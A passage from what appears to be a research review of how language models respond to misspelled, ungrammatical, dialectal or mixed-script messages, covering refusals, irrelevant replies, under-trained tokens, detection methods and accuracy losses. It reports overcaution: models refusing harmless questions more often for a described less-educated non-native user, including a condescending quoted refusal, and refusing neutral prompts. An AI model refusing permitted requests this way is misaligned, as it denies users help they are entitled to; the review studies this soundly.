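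The title slightly overstates what the models "know", because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. The questions were also correctly spelled. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and others of similar age or older, so current models may ask for clarification more often. Su and Cardie suggest that training discourages such questions, because it rewards answers that human raters find helpful, and a clarifying question seldom looks helpful. This explanation would also apply to noisy messages.

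In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested 76 models. Sixty of their prompts were keyboard mashes, stray punctuation, emoji, or openers such as "help" and "it doesn't work", for which the ideal reply is a few words like "Please rephrase." They found a failure they call vacuum-filling, in which a model writes at length about an input that contains almost nothing. But their score counts the characters beyond the ideal reply, so a rambling request for clarification scores the same as an equally long essay on a guessed topic, and we can't tell from it how often the models asked for clarification.

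People don't always ask for clarification either. In a building task described in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), a human builder given the ambiguous instruction "the same thing" went ahead without asking, and later found that a lot of work had to be mirrored. A language model given the ambiguous phrase "the previous one" asked which of the two possible readings was right.

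A model may attempt a task without asking for clarification even when the instructions are severely misspelled. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) corrupted the instructions in translation requests to six models, at the extreme by replacing characters at random throughout. This mainly made the models worse at following the instructions, and they sometimes added unwanted text or translated into the wrong language. The quality of the translations declined surprisingly little. But the experiment left the language names and the text for translation intact, which were enough to suggest what the sender wanted.

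### Refusals and imperfect English

The best-known evidence that models refuse some users more than others comes from Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, and counted a refusal whenever the model chose no answer. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the time when the biography described a less educated, non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. The other two models did not refuse more often with that biography. GPT-4 refused 0.03% of the time with it and 0.19% without a biography, and Llama 3 refused 1.83% of the time with it and 1.95% without.

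In one refusal, Claude told the user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". This reply would fit almost any technical question from that user, but hardly any question from someone else. The swap test can therefore detect it only by changing the question while keeping the user's biography the same.

The biography is the variable in this experiment, and the question stays the same, so the result doesn't show how models treat a misspelled question. Haq and Saldías tried to separate what users state about themselves from how they write. Each of their six conditions contained about 2,200 prompts for Gemma. These are the numbers of evasive replies in four of them:

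| Condition | Evasive replies | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English, user states that he is Black | 630 | about 29% |
| African American English, no statement | 116 | about 5% |
| Standard English, no statement | 95 | about 4% |
| Singapore English, no statement | 16 | under 1% |

The paper concludes that dialect lowers the refusal rate to almost nothing, but most of the drop seems to come from leaving out the statement of identity. Plain standard English with no stated identity also drew few evasions, and African American English drew slightly more. Singapore English drew fewer than plain standard English, but each dialect was tested with only one version of the instruction, so the wording may explain the difference. The other model tested, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused.

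*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) also found only a small difference. Llama-3.1-8B refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% in standard English, usually citing rules against profiling people, while two other models almost never refused. Dialects have their own grammar and are not faulty English, so neither result is strong evidence about typos.

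Several studies suggest that refusals depend more on wording than on meaning. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models refused more often to judge whether a text was offensive when the prompt didn't insist on an answer, with Llama2-13B refusing 74% of the time. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) attributes part of the problem to safety training in which responses open with a standard refusal statement, which makes models more sensitive to superficial cues. If so, a misspelling could lower the refusal rate by hiding the word that triggers a refusal, or raise it by making the message resemble something the model learned to refuse.

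Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, come closest to testing non-native English itself. They had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at several levels of fluency and collected responses from 34 models. Response quality, rated on a five-point scale, was 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for each step up a four-level scale for one aspect of fluency, such as spelling and punctuation. They measured quality, not refusals, but the averages roughly limit how much more often the models could have refused less fluent requests. If a refusal scores 1 and a typical answer scores 4, about five extra refusals per 100 responses would produce the whole 0.14-point difference.

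It remains unclear whether misspelling a harmless request makes a model more likely to refuse it. None of these studies sent the same requests with and without spelling errors and counted the refusals, though that experiment would take little effort.

### When the reply stops depending on the message

Irrelevant replies have at least two causes besides distraction by irrelevant text in the message. One is that the model stops using the input while it writes. The evidence for this again comes largely from machine translation. In that field, "hallucination" originally meant a translation unrelated to its source, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025).

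A translation model predicts each word $w_t$ from the source sentence $x$ and from the words it has already written. The problem arises when the source no longer makes a difference:

$$P(w_t \mid x, w_1 \dots w_{t-1}) \approx P(w_t \mid w_1 \dots w_{t-1})$$

The model is then continuing its own text. The result can be fluent because the preceding words are often enough for the model to choose a grammatical next word.

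Lee and colleagues proposed testing for this in 2018 by changing the source slightly and seeing whether the translation changed completely. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used this test to find out which sentences are vulnerable. They trained small German-to-English models on random subsets of 160,000 sentence pairs. They identified the 100 sentences that the models had memorised most, meaning those the models translated much better when trained on them, and drew 100 others at random for comparison.

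They added each of 30 common words in turn to the start of each sentence, giving 3,000 trials per set of 100 sentences. A trial counted as a hallucination if the original translation overlapped reasonably well with the correct one (a score above 0.09 on a scale of 0 to 1) and the new translation had almost nothing in common with the original (below 0.01). At least one added word caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences and in only one of the random ones. The size of this gap depended on how memorisation was measured. With the crudest measure, the counts were 8 memorised sentences and 4 random ones.

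One explanation is that the model treats a memorised sentence as a single cue, and an extra word disrupts it. Users' messages rarely appear word for word in the training data, so this should mostly affect famous quotations, well-known riddles and similar text.

Raunak and colleagues also produced irrelevant translations by adding 21,000 wrong sentence pairs to the training data, about 12% of the total. In one version, they used each of 21 English sentences as the "translation" of 1,000 different German ones. The resulting model translated a German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". Pairing many inputs with one output trains a model to rely less on the input. Safety training that pairs thousands of requests with the same refusal is similar and may partly explain default replies, though this is only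 an analogy.

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) estimated how much each source word contributed to a model's output during such translations and found that the model largely ignored the source. The researchers triggered the failure by corrupting the beginning of the model's own output, so the result confirms what happens during a hallucination but doesn't show that typos cause one.

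Typos sometimes cause irrelevant output. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) collected English-to-Chinese hallucinations that appeared only after a small change to the source. Misspellings produced 623 of them, capitalising random words produced 270, and inserting one token at the start produced 1,307. These are counts of examples gathered for study, so they don't measure how often each change causes a hallucination.

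Large language models also produce unrelated translations, but the source sentence alone apparently doesn't explain them. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025), 2,178 English sentences led to hallucinations when translated into Chinese, but only 5 to 19 of them did so for each of the other target languages. If certain sentences were confusing in themselves, the overlap should have been much larger. Many of the outputs were repetitive, which would make them easier to spot than a fluent but unrelated sentence.

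All of this concerns translation, where the output should follow the input closely. A chat model has more freedom in what it writes, so ordinary typos could lead to replies completely unrelated to the message at a very different rate.

### Tokens the model hardly saw in training

The other cause is a token that the model never properly learned. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts to represent how the token is used. If a token never appears in the training text, its input embedding stays near its starting value or shrinks towards zero. The model then receives almost no information at that position and may produce something unrelated.

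A model's vocabulary can contain tokens missing from its training data because developers build the vocabulary first, often from a different collection of text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A string that is common in that collection gets its own token even if it is rare everywhere else. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several tokens in the StarCoder2 vocabulary to a single document that used a very long variable name. GPT-2's vocabulary contains usernames such as "TheNitromeFan", along with the fragment "TheNitrome" left over from an earlier merge.

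One method for finding under-trained tokens first ranks all tokens by how small their embeddings are, or by how closely they resemble the embeddings of tokens known to be unused. It then prompts the model to repeat each token in the top 2%. A token counts as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt. In the open model OLMo, testing all 49,575 eligible tokens found 191 under-trained ones. Testing only the top 2% found 175 of these with 993 tests.

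Typically 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary was under-trained. A mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model seems to be an important reason. GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same text for both, had only 10 confirmed under-trained tokens, while OLMo, which uses essentially the same vocabulary with different training data, had more than 170.

OpenAI's models before GPT-4o responded to many under-trained tokens with unrelated text and then couldn't distinguish that text from the original input, or they produced repetitive text. One such token, a single Chinese character, appeared to make GPT-4o produce an end token, so under-trained tokens might also cause empty responses.

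*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that such tokens persist in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. It also gives an example in which one missing space changes the subject of a model's reply. When asked about "fort awesome", the model gave the relevant answer, describing a library of icons, but when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, it described a game about building forts.

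They report rates of 17.17% of the vocabulary for Llama-3.1-8B and 11.86% for Qwen3.8-27B, much higher than Land and Bartolo's, because they also count tokens that a model can't spell or whose letters it can't count. A model may fail those tests and still understand the word, so Land and Bartolo's lower figures are a better guide to irrelevant replies.

Tang and colleagues provide some evidence about the cause as well. They replaced each faulty token with ordinary tokens that spell the same text, leaving the model itself unchanged, and on average 85.1% of the faulty tokens then passed all three tests. The input had the same letters, so the division into tokens must have been responsible for those failures. (Shorter tokens also make letters easier to count, so not all of the improvement is necessarily about under-training.)

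Most typing errors should not produce under-trained tokens. A misspelling such as "lnog" has no token of its own, so the tokenizer splits it into short pieces that are common in the training data. Missing spaces, pasted code and unusual characters seem more dangerous. In Mistral's models, most under-trained tokens were runs of punctuation ending in a carriage return, an invisible character that can be copied along with text. Random strings in several scripts are a plausible trigger for the same reason, though endless deliberation is the better-documented response to them. If one word seems to have caused a strange reply, asking the model to repeat that word is a quick check.

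### Detecting these replies automatically

The simplest detector for default replies is a list of phrases. Haq and Saldías used one with entries such as "I cannot" and "provide the full prompt", and compared it with human judgements on 504 responses. It raised no false alarms and found 98.5% of the refusals. But they had compiled the list from responses in the same experiment, where every task was to complete a sentence. In ordinary chats, their entry "please provide" would also flag valid replies that contain the phrase, such as a draft email to a landlord.

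Detectors built for another purpose can do much worse. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) applied several bias-measurement tools to refusals. A classifier of toxic language flagged none of them. A lexicon of hurtful words flagged all of them, but only because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and the lexicon contained "can". A language model acting as judge flagged about one in fifteen. It was given one response at a time, so it could not detect that one group of users received more refusals than another.

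Comparing replies with each other avoids that limitation. A tester can send a few hundred messages on unrelated subjects, use an embedding model to turn each whole reply into a vector $e_i$, and compute its average similarity to the others:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Default replies should have high values because they resemble each other, whereas real answers about eggs and tax differ. The method will miss a default reply that repeats a word from the message ("I'm afraid I can't help with eggs") or one that occurs only once, since no other reply resembles it. It will wrongly flag short answers such as "Yes" and good answers that share a template. It also needs messages on different subjects, since a hundred good answers about eggs will look alike.

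With an open model, the tester can measure dependence on the input directly, by comparing the reply's probability after its own message $x$ with its probability after unrelated ones:

$$S(r) = \log P(r \mid x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(r \mid x'_i)$$

Suppose that "Could you rephrase that?" has a log-probability of −6 after the egg question and an average of −7 after the other messages, so its score is 1. If "About six minutes in boiling water" has a log-probability of −5 after the egg question and an average of −30 after the others, its score is 25. A reply about football that ignored the egg question would also score low, so the method can find both default and irrelevant replies. It would miss a paragraph on the nutritional value of eggs, because the egg question makes that paragraph more probable even though the paragraph doesn't answer it.

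Lee and colleagues designed a test for translation that compares a model's output for a noisy input with its output for the clean version. When the test is used to find irrelevant replies in chat, it produces many false alarms, because two good answers to the same question can have few words in common. It also misses any case in which the reply to the clean message was irrelevant too.

Checks for gibberish don't catch irrelevant replies that are fluent. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes two such checks used during the model's training. One flagged any response containing a stretch that compressed to less than 5% of its original size, a sign of heavy repetition. The other tracked the share of rare tokens as a sign of garbled text. A fluent paragraph about railways would pass both. It would also pass the judge in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*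 (2026), which is instructed to accept any response that is coherent throughout, even if it is wrong or a refusal.

The most direct option is a relevance judge, a model that decides whether a reply addresses the request. It should see the clean version of the message, since noise might cause errors in its judgments too. Zhou and colleagues similarly gave their judge a reference translation of each request. Its quality scores correlated at 0.55 with those of two human raters, which is useful for averages but not reliable enough for individual replies. Relevance is probably easier to judge than quality, but a judge may still accept a confident, on-topic reply that never answers the question, or reject a good clarification request because it contains no answer.

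When failures are rare, even a good judge can flag mostly good replies. If one reply in 1,000 is irrelevant, and the judge catches every one but also flags 1% of the good replies, about ten of every eleven flags will be false. Someone therefore has to read the flagged replies before counting them as failures.

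## Spelling errors, broken grammar and mixed scripts

Most people and most language models can read "how lnog shoud i boil an eg". Still, models usually give more wrong answers when researchers misspell questions but leave them readable. The increase ranges from almost nothing to most of the questions in a test. Nearly all of these experiments recorded only accuracy, so it is mostly unknown whether misspellings also lead to more empty or default replies.

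### How an edit changes the tokens

A tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding cuts up new text by applying its merges in the order it learned them. A toy tokenizer with four merges is enough to show what a typo does:

| Merge | "long" | "lnog" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | l · o · n · g | l · n · o · g |
| n + g | l · o · ng | no change |
| n + o | no change | l · no · g |
| o + ng | l · ong | no change |
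| l + ong | long | no change |

The correct word becomes one token, while the misspelling, which has the same four letters, becomes three, one of which is "no". Real tokenizers have many thousands of merges and differ in the pieces they produce, but they also split misspelled words into more tokens. When Zhu and colleagues put keyboard errors into 10% of the words in a set of maths questions, the length of a question rose from 59 tokens to 62, and about 92% of the original tokens survived.

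Dropping a word changes the tokens much less. Leaving "should" out of "How long should I boil an egg" removes that word's token and moves each later token one place forward, but the remaining words are as easy to recognise as before.

A change of script can alter the tokens more than a spelling error or broken grammar does. Many tokenizers work on bytes, and in UTF-8, the standard encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte while a Cyrillic letter takes two. "Boil" is four bytes and its Russian equivalent "варить" is twelve, so the Russian word can become anywhere from one to twelve tokens, depending on how many Russian merges the tokenizer learned. A single Cyrillic "о" inside the English word "bоil" looks the same on screen, but it replaces one byte with two different ones and blocks the merges that would have built the word.

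An edit can cause a wrong answer without adding any tokens. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a catalogue of 68 small text edits, gives examples from a multiple-choice science test where doubling a space or swapping in a commonly confused word turned a right answer into a wrong one. Only the doubled space made the question longer in tokens.

### How a model reassembles a damaged word

A model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates it through a stack of layers. Each layer first uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, then transforms each vector separately with a small network called the MLP. A word split into three tokens starts as three separate vectors, which the layers have to combine into a representation of the whole word.

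Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this with words that normally have a single token in the model Llama 2. They fed the model each word cut in two, and near the top of the stack they compared the vector at the second piece with the vector of the intact word:

$$c = \cos(h_{\text{split}}, h_{\text{whole}})$$

A score near 1 means the model has put the word back together. "Poor" cut into "po" and "or" scored 0.91, but "error" cut into "err" and "or" scored only 0.48. The model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time for the highest-scoring fifth of the split words, but only 24% of the time for the lowest-scoring fifth. After "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

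One experiment tested where the repair happens by copying parts of the computation from a successful word into a failed one. In pairs such as "po|or" and "err|or", which share the second piece, copying the attention output of the second layer closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. In pairs such as "fo|lder" and "fo|od", which share the first piece, copying the attention output closed only 1%, while copying the MLP's output closed 53%. Attention therefore seems to pass information about the earlier pieces to the last one, and the MLP seems to turn the combination into a word. Across twelve models, most of this processing happened in the first 6% to 30% of the layers.

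The tokens of a misspelled word spell the wrong thing, so the model needs other clues. According to *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), some neurons in the early and late layers help repair typos using the neighbouring tokens, and either group can do this without the other. Neurons in the middle layers use the wider context, which is presumably how a model reads "eg" as "egg" after "boil an". The repair isn't completely reliable even for ordinary words, since *From Tokens to Words* (2024) could never recover 23% of multi-token words from the vector of their last token.

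Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, ran tests that help to separate the harm done by splitting words from the harm done by wrong letters. They used GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems. When they left the spelling unchanged but forced the tokenizer to treat every character as a token, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 91.4%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 93.6% to 88.3%. Splitting each word at a random point lowered both models' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

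Changing the letters did far more damage:

| Change to the problem | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Letters of every word shuffled | 90.4% | 40.7% | 35.8% |
| Four typos in every word | 16.0% | 1.1% | 6.9% |

The shuffling scrambled every word of three or more letters, so the digits stayed intact. One of the shuffled problems begins "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi", which was originally "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber". DeepSeek-Reasoner solved nine in ten such problems. The typos were much harder because they destroyed some of a word's letters, whereas shuffling keeps them all. Each word went through a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion, which could turn "should" into "shxud1".

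Zhu and colleagues conclude instead that the damage comes mainly from fragmentation, the breaking of words into unusual pieces. In their data, answers to questions with more fragmented words were considerably more likely to change from right to wrong. But those words were also misspelled, so the measure doesn't separate the effect of fragmentation from that of wrong letters. Their controlled comparison doesn't settle the question either. On 500 questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.2% with keyboard errors and 66.2% with harmless padding of the same length, a difference of ten questions. With swapped letters, which fragmented the text just as much as the keyboard errors, it scored 68.2%. Together, the two papers suggest that models, at least large ones, cope well with fragmented words as long as the letters are right.

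Zhu and colleagues also found that damaged words attract a lot of attention, which the paper calls "attention diversion". When 30% of words had swapped letters, the damaged tokens received 53% of the attention in Qwen3.5-9B. The models must have been using these fragments to work out the intended words, because suppressing attention to them reduced accuracy on maths by up to 31 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the original attention pattern while leaving the misspelled tokens in place made accuracy worse. Restoring the correct tokens closed 56% of the gap and restoring both closed 71%, though these figures are very rough because they come from only 100 questions.

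### What the later layers do with the damage

*How Perturbations Propagate* compared six kinds of edit in 300 passages from Wikipedia. The models were small, four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5, none with more than about 1.5 billion parameters. One measure was how far the model's continuation of an edited passage differed from its continuation of the clean one, on a scale where 0 means identical. These are the results for the smallest GPT-2 when the edits affected 5% of the text:

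| Edit | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 |
| Random words | 0.21 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 |

Typos had a much larger measured effect than synonyms here, but they also altered more words. The 5% rate applies to characters in the top two rows and to words or tokens in the others. If each letter has a 5% chance of an error, a five-letter word has a $0.95^5$, or 77%, chance of staying intact, so typos damaged roughly 23% of such words, while synonyms replaced 5%. The measure also doesn't distinguish worse continuations from merely different ones, and the paper reports neither accuracy nor empty replies.

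Typos and random characters changed GPT-2's internal vectors the most, while shuffling changed them relatively little. The paper acknowledges that this result, too, is hard to interpret. A typo adds tokens, so the fiftieth token of the edited passage may belong to a different word from the fiftieth token of the clean one.

A comparison of larger models avoids part of that problem by averaging the vectors over the whole text before comparing them. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, measured the gap between clean and noisy text at each layer $L$ as

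$$\text{divergence}(L) = 1 - \cos(\bar{h}^{\text{clean}}_L, \bar{h}^{\text{noisy}}_L)$$

In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the gap was largest in the early layers and, for most kinds of noise, shrank by 20–60% by the last layer. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, the gap started small and grew. Of three sizes of Qwen2.5, the largest had the steepest growth.

In a direct comparison, Llama-3-8B's final gap was about five times as large as Phi-3.5's, but Llama-3-8B made fewer mistakes. It still solved 87% to 90% of the problems it had solved when they were clean, compared with 60% to 72% for Phi-3.5. The size of the internal disturbance is therefore a poor guide to how often answers go wrong, and these layer studies mainly help to explain how repair works.

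### How much accuracy typos cost

Zhu and colleagues' main experiment used 1,000 questions from each of four tests, with three random seeds. They put a typo in 10% of the words, either replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two adjacent letters. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, average accuracy over the four tests fell by 11 to 17 points. Adding "um" and "you know" had almost no effect on accuracy.

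The paper concludes that maths suffers most. Its scores for Qwen3.5-9B look less clear once guessing is taken into account. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no test scores 50%, so accuracy there can't sensibly fall much further, while a guess at the answer to a maths problem is almost never right. If $g$ is the score from guessing, $A$ the clean accuracy and $A'$ the accuracy with typos, the share of real ability that survives is

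$$K = \frac{A' - g}{A - g}$$

| Test | Guessing | Clean | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters | $K$, keyboard | $K$, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no about a passage) | 50% | 87.8% | 80.3% | 81.2% | 80% | 83% |
| PIQA (everyday physics, two options) | 50% | 89.2% | 72.5% | 72.1% | 57% | 56% |
| HellaSwag (what happens next, four options) | 25% | 86.3% | 69.3% | 70.8% | 72% | 75% |
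| GSM8K (maths, open answer) | 0% | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84% | 67% |

With keyboard errors, all four models, including Qwen3.5-9B, keep the most of their ability on maths and the least on PIQA. Swapped letters hurt maths more than keyboard errors do, and the damage grows with heavier noise. When 30% of words had an error, average maths accuracy fell below 20% for both kinds of error.

Some of that may be an artefact. Zhu and colleagues report that damaged numbers were the main source of failures on GSM8K. A swap that turned 16 into 61 would have changed the problem, so an answer marked wrong may have been correct for the problem the model received. The size of the effect also varies within the paper. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B lost 18 points on maths to keyboard errors and 28 to swaps, but in the controlled comparison on 500 questions it lost 5 points and 1 point respectively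 at the same error rate. The choice of questions is very unlikely to explain so large a difference.

Swapped letters did less harm to stronger models. GPT-5.4 lost 5.0 points on average with reasoning off and 8.7 with it on, while the four smaller models lost 13 to 17. With keyboard errors, GPT-5.4 kept this advantage only when reasoning was off, and at high reasoning effort it lost more than any other model in the comparison. Unlike a keyboard error, a swap keeps all of a word's letters. Stronger models seem to be particularly good at recovering a word from its letters in the wrong order, which fits with DeepSeek-Reasoner's success on shuffled words.

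*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* covers more languages and heavier noise. It tested 18 open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters in 12 languages, with typos at rates of 10%, 40% and 70% of the number of words. The typos went into the question but not the instructions, and the program left numbers alone. Three worked examples preceded each question. (They show the model what kind of reply to give, so they probably also make default replies rarer than they would be in a chat.)

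Accuracy fell as the rate rose. The Qwen models dropped from about 40% to about 27% on maths at the highest rate, while at 10% their scores on language inference hardly moved. In language inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The paper concludes that classification holds up better than reasoning. That is a fair description of the raw scores, but guessing matters here too, because it earns 33% on a task with three options. The paper gives exact figures for one model, Gemma-3-4B, in four languages:

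| Typo rate | Language inference | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.8% | 53.8% |
| 40% | 49.3% | 42.7% |
| 70% | 43.2% | 38.8% |

Between the 10% and 70% rates, Gemma lost fewer points on inference (12.6) than on maths (15), but it kept only 44% of its margin over guessing on inference, compared with 72% on maths.

The kind of typo made a great difference. At the 70% rate, Gemma's maths score was 38.8% with typos that follow the keyboard layout, 12.0% with typos that ignore it, and 16.4% with errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history. The paper suggests that models cope better with realistic typos because they saw similar ones in training. But the Wikipedia errors are real, and they lowered the score nearly as much as the unrealistic typos did, possibly because some of them replace a word with one that means something else.

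At the 10% rate, English scores fell by 3% to 6% of their clean value for two of the model families and rose slightly for the third, while Bengali scores fell by 6% to 18%. Larger Gemma models lost a smaller share of their score than smaller ones, but the Qwen models showed no such trend.

### Choosing a model for misspelled input

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) ran a more practical test in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*. Intent classification means assigning a request to a category, such as "set an alarm" for "wake me at seven". They gave 41 open models 500 requests to a voice assistant, with 60 possible categories, and then repeated the test with typos. They analysed the 28 models that scored above 30% on the clean requests.

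Their conclusion is that clean accuracy doesn't predict robustness to typos. The main example is Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had the highest clean score and lost nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Subtracting the losses gives a slightly different picture:

| Model | Clean | Loss from typos | With typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 points | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 6.9 points | 57.3% |
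| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 points | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 points | 25.9% |

With typos, the "fragile" and "robust" models are five requests apart, and the typos came from a single random seed. The last column is the relevant one for choosing a model for misspelled input, and these two differ little there. The paper recommends Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for such input, which is reasonable if most requests are misspelled, but Qwen2-7B-Instruct would do better on a mixture with many clean requests.

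In the same experiment, converting the requests to lower case caused a loss of exactly 0.0 points for all 28 models. This is almost certainly because of the data. A capital letter usually changes the tokens, so if the requests had contained many, at least a few of the 14,000 answers should have changed. The requests were probably already in lower case, in which case the test doesn't measure how models handle capitals.

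Results from medicine look more reassuring. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT model, Llama, and BlueBERT, an older kind of model that they used only for classification. The tasks were judging the sentiment of a text, naming the type of condition in a medical abstract, and answering questions about a patient's notes. The researchers added typos, replaced words with similar-sounding ones, or removed words, each at three levels. In 151 of 270 cases (56%), performance improved or fell by less than 5% of its original value.

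Each of the 270 cases is one score under one condition, not a separate experiment. A single run of the sentiment task therefore counts four times, for accuracy, precision, recall and a combination of the last two. Counting each condition once leaves 72 cases, of which 40 were stable or better. That is about the same percentage, but it is based on less evidence. For typos alone, 15 of 24 were stable or better, and in the other nine performance fell by between 5% and 50%.

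Scores that improve with noise also need careful interpretation. One abstract about cancer of the gallbladder had the official label "digestive system disease", but the model classified it as a tumour, a reasonable answer. When the researchers damaged words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model gave the official label, so its score rose because the noise hid relevant information.

Average scores can also hide changes in individual answers that cancel out. Tran reports that swapping in commonly confused words left average accuracy nearly unchanged in every model tested, even though around fifty answers changed in each. About as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

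### Broken grammar and dialect

Most grammatical mistakes leave the words intact, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct them. When Ganesh and colleagues swapped adjacent words at random, the 28 models lost 2.2 points on average and 6.4 at most. Word order matters little in a voice command of about seven words, since "an set alarm for seven" has only one sensible reading. It matters more in "Anna owes Ben ten pounds", where a swap can make it unclear who owes whom.

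Missing words are more serious when they carry the content. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment, removing words was the most harmful change:

| Change | Stable or better | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Removed words | 8 | 12 | 4 |

They removed only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, at rates of up to 50%. In their example, a question about a patient's "scleral icterus and overall quality of life" lost the words "icterus" and "life". A reader can guess "life" but may well not guess "icterus" (jaundice). At the higher rates, many questions probably lost their meaning, so we can infer little from the result about learners of English who leave out "the" or "is".

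Sound-alike words, such as "heel" for "heal", are common in dictated text. They are correctly spelled, so the tokens are ordinary and only the meaning is wrong. Labiosa and colleagues found that they behave differently from typos inside a model. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between clean and noisy text shrank by 35% to 40% for sound-alike words but hardly shrank for typos and most other noise. Context may make the intended word fairly obvious.

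The best evidence on learners' English is still the experiment with translated Chinese requests, which suggests that errors typical of learners reduce performance only slightly. Spelling and grammar also partly overlap inside the model, since the neurons that help repair typos are involved in ordinary grammar too.

Dialect has its own grammar, so there's nothing to repair. In African American English, "She been working there" with a stressed "been" means that she has worked there for a long time. A model that corrects it to "She has been working there" loses part of the meaning. Dialect experiments should therefore ask speakers of the dialect what a sentence means instead of treating the standard English version as the clean original. The studies of refusals found only small differences between African American and standard English when the user stated no identity, but they didn't measure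 whether the answers were equally good.

### Mixed languages and scripts

Three quite different things can put two languages or scripts into one message:

| Form | Example | What the tokenizer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Switching languages | How long should I варить яйцо? | Intact words from two languages |
| Transliteration | Skolko varit yaytso? | Russian words in Latin letters |
| Stray characters | How l·o·n·g should I b·o·i·l an egg? | Words with extra characters inside them |

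In the first form, every word is spelled correctly, so a model that knows both languages has to connect words across languages but not repair them. A transliterated word is closer to a misspelling. It combines common letters in uncommon ways, so the tokenizer is likely to cut it into short pieces. How well the model handles such words probably depends on how much transliterated text was in its training data, which differs greatly between Hindi, which people often write in Latin letters, and Georgian.

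In an experiment with stray characters, Zhuo and colleagues inserted variation selectors after every visible character of a maths problem. These are invisible characters that normally choose between versions of a symbol, and a person reading the problem on screen would not notice them.

| Invisible characters after each visible one | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
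| 0 | 94.4% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| 1 | 88.5% | 43.4% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 4.7% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 70.6% | 2.6% | 1.1% |

Few people would produce text like this by accident, and the paper describes it as a way of hiding text from filters. A stray invisible character or two in pasted text should do far less damage. The variety of characters added to the damage, since Qwen3-30B did much better when Zhuo and colleagues repeated a single character throughout instead of drawing from a set of 256.

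The researchers then replaced the invisible characters with a visible letter, so that "boil" became "bAoAiAlA". Adding one "A" after each character lowered Qwen3-30B's score to 3.2%, which was worse than its score with two. The tokenizer caused this by merging many of the added letters with their neighbours, which hid the original letters inside unfamiliar tokens. When they made every character a separate token, one "A" was no longer worse than two. This also suggests that splitting a word does little harm compared with obscuring its letters.

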